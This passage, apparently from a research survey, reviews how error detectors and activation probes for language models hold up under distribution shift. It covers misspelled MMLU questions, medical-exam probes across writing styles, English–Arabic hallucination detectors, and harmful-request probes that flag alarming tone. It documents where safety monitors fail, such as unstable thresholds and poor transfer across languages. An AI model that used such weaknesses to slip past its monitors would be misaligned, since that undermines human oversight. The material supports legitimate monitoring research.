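where z_i is the strength of feature i, Dz is the rebuilt vector, s is the median error on training data, and p_i is the share of training examples in which feature i is active. A feature that is active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 per unit of strength, and one that is active in half of them adds nothing. The score is therefore high when the autoencoder rebuilds the values badly or needs rare features to do it. With a mistake in every word, the small model's internal values activated nearly 30% more features than with clean text.

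The researchers then added mistakes to 5% of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. Misspelling a question normally doesn't change its answer, so these are deviated inputs. Refusing all of them would discard about one right answer for every wrong one with Llama, three with GPT-4o mini and six with GPT-5-thinking-nano. As models improve, refusing unusual inputs discards more right answers for each wrong one, even if the shift still lowers accuracy.

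### Truth probes under changes of style, topic and source

The boundary between inputs a model handles correctly and those it gets wrong is the easiest to apply to general-purpose models, because it requires neither a list of classes nor the training data. A common way to detect errors is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Because a probe learns from labelled examples, it may learn features of those examples that are unrelated to truth.

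Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested this by changing one thing at a time. They paired each of 500 medical exam questions from MedQA with its correct answer and a wrong one. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. For four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe to tell correct answers from wrong ones, using the textbook versions.

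On new questions in textbook style, the probes had an average AUROC of 77.5%. It fell by 9.5 points in the other styles, and the doctor's notes were hardest for every model. In a separate test, probes trained on some medical specialties lost only 3.1 points on others. Changing the exam lowered AUROC more, by 12 points on the medical part of MMLU and 21 on MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance exam questions.

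The comparison slightly understates the loss from a change in style. For each style, the researchers reported the result from whichever layer of the model worked best on that style's test questions, whereas they fixed the layer in advance for the other exams. With other ways of choosing the layer, the loss from style ranged from 8 to 16 points, which is still below the loss on MedMCQA but can exceed the loss on MMLU.

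Question format did not explain the result on MedMCQA. When the researchers rewrote 100 of its questions to look like MedQA, the AUROC went from 56.1% to 55.9%. They suspect the cause is the wrong answers, which different exam writers make tempting in different ways. A probe may partly learn what one exam's wrong answers are like. This also limits what the study can show about failure detection, since a model's own mistakes may not resemble the wrong answers an exam writer invents.

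Training on all four styles recovered 6.1 of the points lost to style, so some of that loss came from a lack of varied examples. Thresholds were less stable than rankings. For one model, the best threshold on the probe's output, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore fail on doctor's notes even if the probe still ranked the answers fairly well.

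Haller and colleagues altered true and false statements with typing errors, unusual word order and translation, then trained new probes on the altered statements, so a drop in performance can't come from unfamiliarity with the new style. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 96% before the changes, and did worse as typing errors and odd word order raised the statements' perplexity. Some of the information a probe needs is apparently weaker in the activations themselves, and more varied training data for the probe could not restore it.

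### From one language to another

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested detectors on answers that the models had written themselves, so it directly tests failure detection. Six models answered the same 772 questions in English and Arabic, and GPT-4o labelled each answer as factually correct or incorrect. The detector was a small network that took as input the changes in a model's activations and attention from layer to layer, and the probabilities of the words it produced. The table gives the AUROC, with the training language first.

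| Model | English → English | Arabic → English | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam | 69.9 | 57.3 | 64.7 | 50.7 |
| Silma | 70.0 | 43.9 | 78.9 | 43.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 67.3 | 66.0 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Ministral | 71.5 | 66.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 69.8 | 59.7 | 70.6 | 66.7 |
| Aya | 82.9 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 73.4 |

On average, detectors trained in the other language scored 13.5 points lower on English answers and 11.9 points lower on Arabic ones than detectors trained in the same language. The drop varied widely between models. For Phi-4-mini, a detector trained in English worked as well on Arabic as one trained in Arabic. For Silma, detectors transferred in either direction did worse than guessing. Aya had the best English detector, but the one trained on its Arabic answers was of little use in English. A developer therefore can't tell from good results in one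 language whether a detector will work in another.

Alansari and colleagues also helped the transfer by rescaling the measurements in each language separately, using the whole test set, because the models gave systematically lower probabilities to Arabic words. A monitor in use would need a batch of answers in the new language to do the same.

### Topic, tone and length

Probes for other properties also pick up surface features of their training examples. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to estimate how well language learners write. The probes performed 37.9% worse on texts from other collections, apparently because they had learned to rely on language and topic.

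Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to separate two classes of requests, harmful and harmless. On one set of prompts, whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words, the probes beat a classifier that used only the text by 15 to 20 points of AUROC. On another set, the lead was as small as 3 points for some models, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes had partly learned to detect an alarming tone, just as some image detectors respond to texture instead of class.

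*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes also struggle with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. Whether inputs get longer or shorter after training may matter. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Obeso and colleagues in which probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers failed on long ones. This suggests that a developer who can label only one kind of answer would do better to label long ones.
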